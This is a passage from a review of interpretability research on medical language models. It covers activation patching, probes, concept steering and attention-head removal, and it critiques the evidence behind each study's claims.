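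The interventions are also fairly strong. In the paper's introductory example, the researchers suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original activity, which pushes the model away from a concept instead of just removing it. In another case study, they write that they needed high strengths to get interesting effects, and they take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The account of the pregnancy case does not describe a control in which they suppressed unrelated features just as strongly.

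In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for models with public weights. Most of the medical studies since then have used simpler methods.

### Activation patching and drug classes

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used it on questions such as which of two compounds, ergotamine or araldite, is a vasoconstrictor (a substance that narrows blood vessels). The answer is ergotamine. They then changed "vasoconstrictor" to "bronchoconstrictor", which makes araldite correct. The method has three steps:

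1. Run the original question and save the internal activity.
2. Run the changed question.
3. Run the changed question again, but replace the activity at one place with the saved activity from the original.

If the model switches back to ergotamine, the activity at that place carries information that determines the answer. Let $D$ be the model's score for ergotamine minus its score for araldite. The size of the effect is

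$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{changed}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference. If $D$ is 3 for the original question, −2 for the changed one and 1.8 after patching, the effect is 3.8/5, or 0.76.

Khwaja and colleagues found the same average maximum effect when they patched the name of the drug class in two Llama-based models, compared with 0.80 for the last word fragment of the prompt. They had to patch about ten layers at once because single layers had little effect. The early layers mattered most, and the researchers conclude that these layers are key to storing knowledge of drug classes.

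The two questions differ only in the class name, so copying activity at the start of the first layer amounts to swapping part of the name back. A strong early effect is therefore partly a result of the test's design. It shows where the model takes in the question, but the fact that ergotamine narrows blood vessels could be stored elsewhere.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal activity. The probes distinguished drugs that stimulate a receptor from drugs that block it almost perfectly, even when using activity from before the first layer. At that stage the activity represents little more than the words themselves, so a probe could succeed just from the difference in spelling between "agonists" and "antagonists".

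### A map of medical knowledge

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) used patching and three other methods to map five models with public weights. They also removed layers one at a time and had GPT-4o grade the damage to the answer, measured how sensitive the output was to each layer's weights, and plotted how the internal activity clustered.

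In Llama 3.3-70B, most of the medical knowledge appeared in the first half of the layers. Symptoms appeared in layers 0–9 and 15–40, diseases in 0–5 or 27–37, and drugs in 15–45. These ranges overlap too much to show whether a diagnosis moves through the layers from symptoms to disease to treatment, as might be expected.

The model's representation of a patient's age jumps between 17 and 18, as if becoming an adult mattered more than being a year older. Its representations of late Parkinson's disease are closer to those of good health than its representations of some earlier stages are, though this may partly come from plotting the activity in two dimensions, which can distort distances. Developers could use such a map to decide which layers to retrain, but it doesn't show what the model did for a particular patient.

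### Removing the parts that follow misleading text

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of two failures in medical models that read both images and text. In the first, a misleading sentence overrides a clear image. For example, a model detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray but changes its answer because the text says the patient has no cough. In the second, the model gives a definite answer even though the important part of the image is hidden.

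The researchers first patched whole layers to find where the misleading text took effect. Within those layers, they looked for attention heads (separate units of the model's attention) whose removal reduced the failure without much harm to answers on ordinary questions. They ran a similar search for the hidden-image case. The heads selected for misleading text made up less than 1% of all heads.

| Model and failure | Unaltered model | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
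|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B follows misleading text placed before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B follows misleading text placed just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| InternVL3.5 4B follows misleading text placed just before the answer | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B correctly answers "unknown" when the image is masked | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3.5 4B correctly answers "unknown" when the image is masked | 22.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% |

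The random removals show that the improvement depends on which heads the researchers remove, and that removing the wrong ones can make a model worse. In Hulu-Med, text placed just before the answer still won 70% of the time, so other parts of the model must also carry that text's influence.

The claim that normal performance was preserved is less well supported. Zhu and colleagues base it on the small share of answers that changed from right to wrong, 0.51% in the first row. But 30.77% changed from wrong to right, and the difference of 30.26 points exactly matches the fall from 44.62% to 14.36%. The figures match in the same way in the other rows on misleading text. Both shares therefore seem to come from questions with misleading text, not ordinary ones. The researchers did check each head's effect on ordinary accuracy when selecting it, which offers some reassurance.

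This kind of intervention could be very useful for studying the hints that explanations leave unmentioned, described in the previous section. If removing these heads reverses a diagnosis and the explanation never mentioned the misleading sentence, the explanation left out something that affected the diagnosis.

### Clinical concept centers

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) worked with broader concepts, such as "circulatory disease". They ran 8,617 hospital discharge summaries through 11 models with public weights. Each summary's main diagnosis code placed it in one of 17 groups, mostly organ systems. For each group, they calculated how its average feature activity differed from that of the other summaries. They call the resulting direction in the model's activity a concept center.

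They then pushed each model's activity in the direction of the correct group while it classified new summaries. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.376 to about 0.445. After they subtracted the effect of equally strong random pushes, an increase of 0.044 remained. Pushing the opposite way lowered the probability.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a positive effect in all 11 models and conclude that the models use these concepts causally. That conclusion is too strong for some of the Gemma models. Two of the 11 confidence intervals include zero, and in two models no effect remains after subtracting the effect of the random pushes. Even where the effect is clear, pushing a model towards "circulatory disease" shows only that the concept can affect its answer. To show that the concept decided the original answer, they would need to remove it, as Lindsey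 and colleagues did with preeclampsia. When the models wrote their own diagnoses, the pushes added 1.1 to 2.3 correct answers per hundred.

The researchers also tested whether concept centers could predict which answers clinicians would prefer. A senior orthopedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers to musculoskeletal questions without knowing how the researchers had prompted the model. They preferred the answer with stronger musculoskeletal activity in 56% of all pairs, which could be chance. In the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in activity, they preferred it 76% of the time, but that quarter contains only about 50 judgments. The researchers measured the activity while the model was writing, so an answer that stayed on bones and joints might score higher for that reason alone, and orthopedic readers might well prefer it too.

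### Information that the answer doesn't use

A model can represent a concept internally without acting on it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%), although a probe on its internal activity separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

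The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but they are subtracting a detection rate, which depends on a cut-off, from a ranking score, which doesn't. The probe could also have sorted many messages by their source, because physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that recognized only the source would correctly sort 92% of the hazardous messages and 73% of the harmless ones, for an AUROC of 0.83. The real probe scored higher, so it probably detected some medical danger as well.

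They tried to correct the model by adding to its activity the average difference between detected and missed hazards, which fixed 6 of the 79 misses but broke 6 of the 65 correct detections. The best method fixed 19 misses and broke 4 detections. Raising 20 features associated with hazards changed no answers. An explanation that cited one of those features would have referred to something real inside the model, but these tests did not show that the feature affected its answers.

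The exam format may add to the problem. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three models the same 60 cases with and without multiple-choice options. Features associated with medicine were active while the models read the case in either format, but inactive when they chose a letter. The researchers tracked only three such features per layer, so others could still have carried the diagnosis. Free text raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17 points and lowered a larger model's by 10. Because the removal tests on MedQA also used answer options, they might give different results with open questions.

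### The missing comparison

In their rubric review, revised on October 1, 2026, Jiang and colleagues report finding no clinical work that either intervened on internal representations to trace causes or measured the difference between internal and written reasoning. They say such research exists only outside medicine.

This was already out of date on internal interventions. Marinescu et al., Khwaja et al., Basu et al. and Zhu et al. had all published medical studies using them. Khwaja et al. also cite earlier work by Ahsan et al., who patched a model's representation of a patient's gender and changed its clinical predictions.

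The claim holds up much better for written reasoning. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) comes close. It sorts wrong medical reasoning by type of error, such as stating a false medical fact, and trains probes on the model's internal activity at the end of the text. This links internal activity to errors in the writing, but doesn't test whether the writing describes how the model reached its answer.

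| Study | Internal intervention | What the researchers compared with internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Suppressed features | The answer; they print the rationale but don't test it step by step |
| Marinescu and colleagues | Patched and removed layers | Medical categories and changes in the answer |
| Khwaja and colleagues | Patched activity | The choice between two compounds |
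| Basu and colleagues | Pushed activity towards "hazard" | Whether the response flagged the hazard |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | None in the main comparison | The answer format |
| Zhu and colleagues | Patched layers and removed attention heads | Whether the model followed misleading text or answered "unknown" |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Pushed activity towards a disease group | Diagnosis codes and clinicians' preferences |

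The pregnancy case suggests a design for the missing study. Researchers would collect a model's explanations for a few hundred patients and list the steps in each before looking inside the model. For every stated step, they would search for matching features, suppress them, and compare the effect with what happens when they suppress equally active features that the explanation doesn't mention. Haiku's rationale would pass this test for preeclampsia. For the man with swollen ankles, they could suppress any features that represent the danger of a heart attack and see whether Haiku still asks about chest pain.
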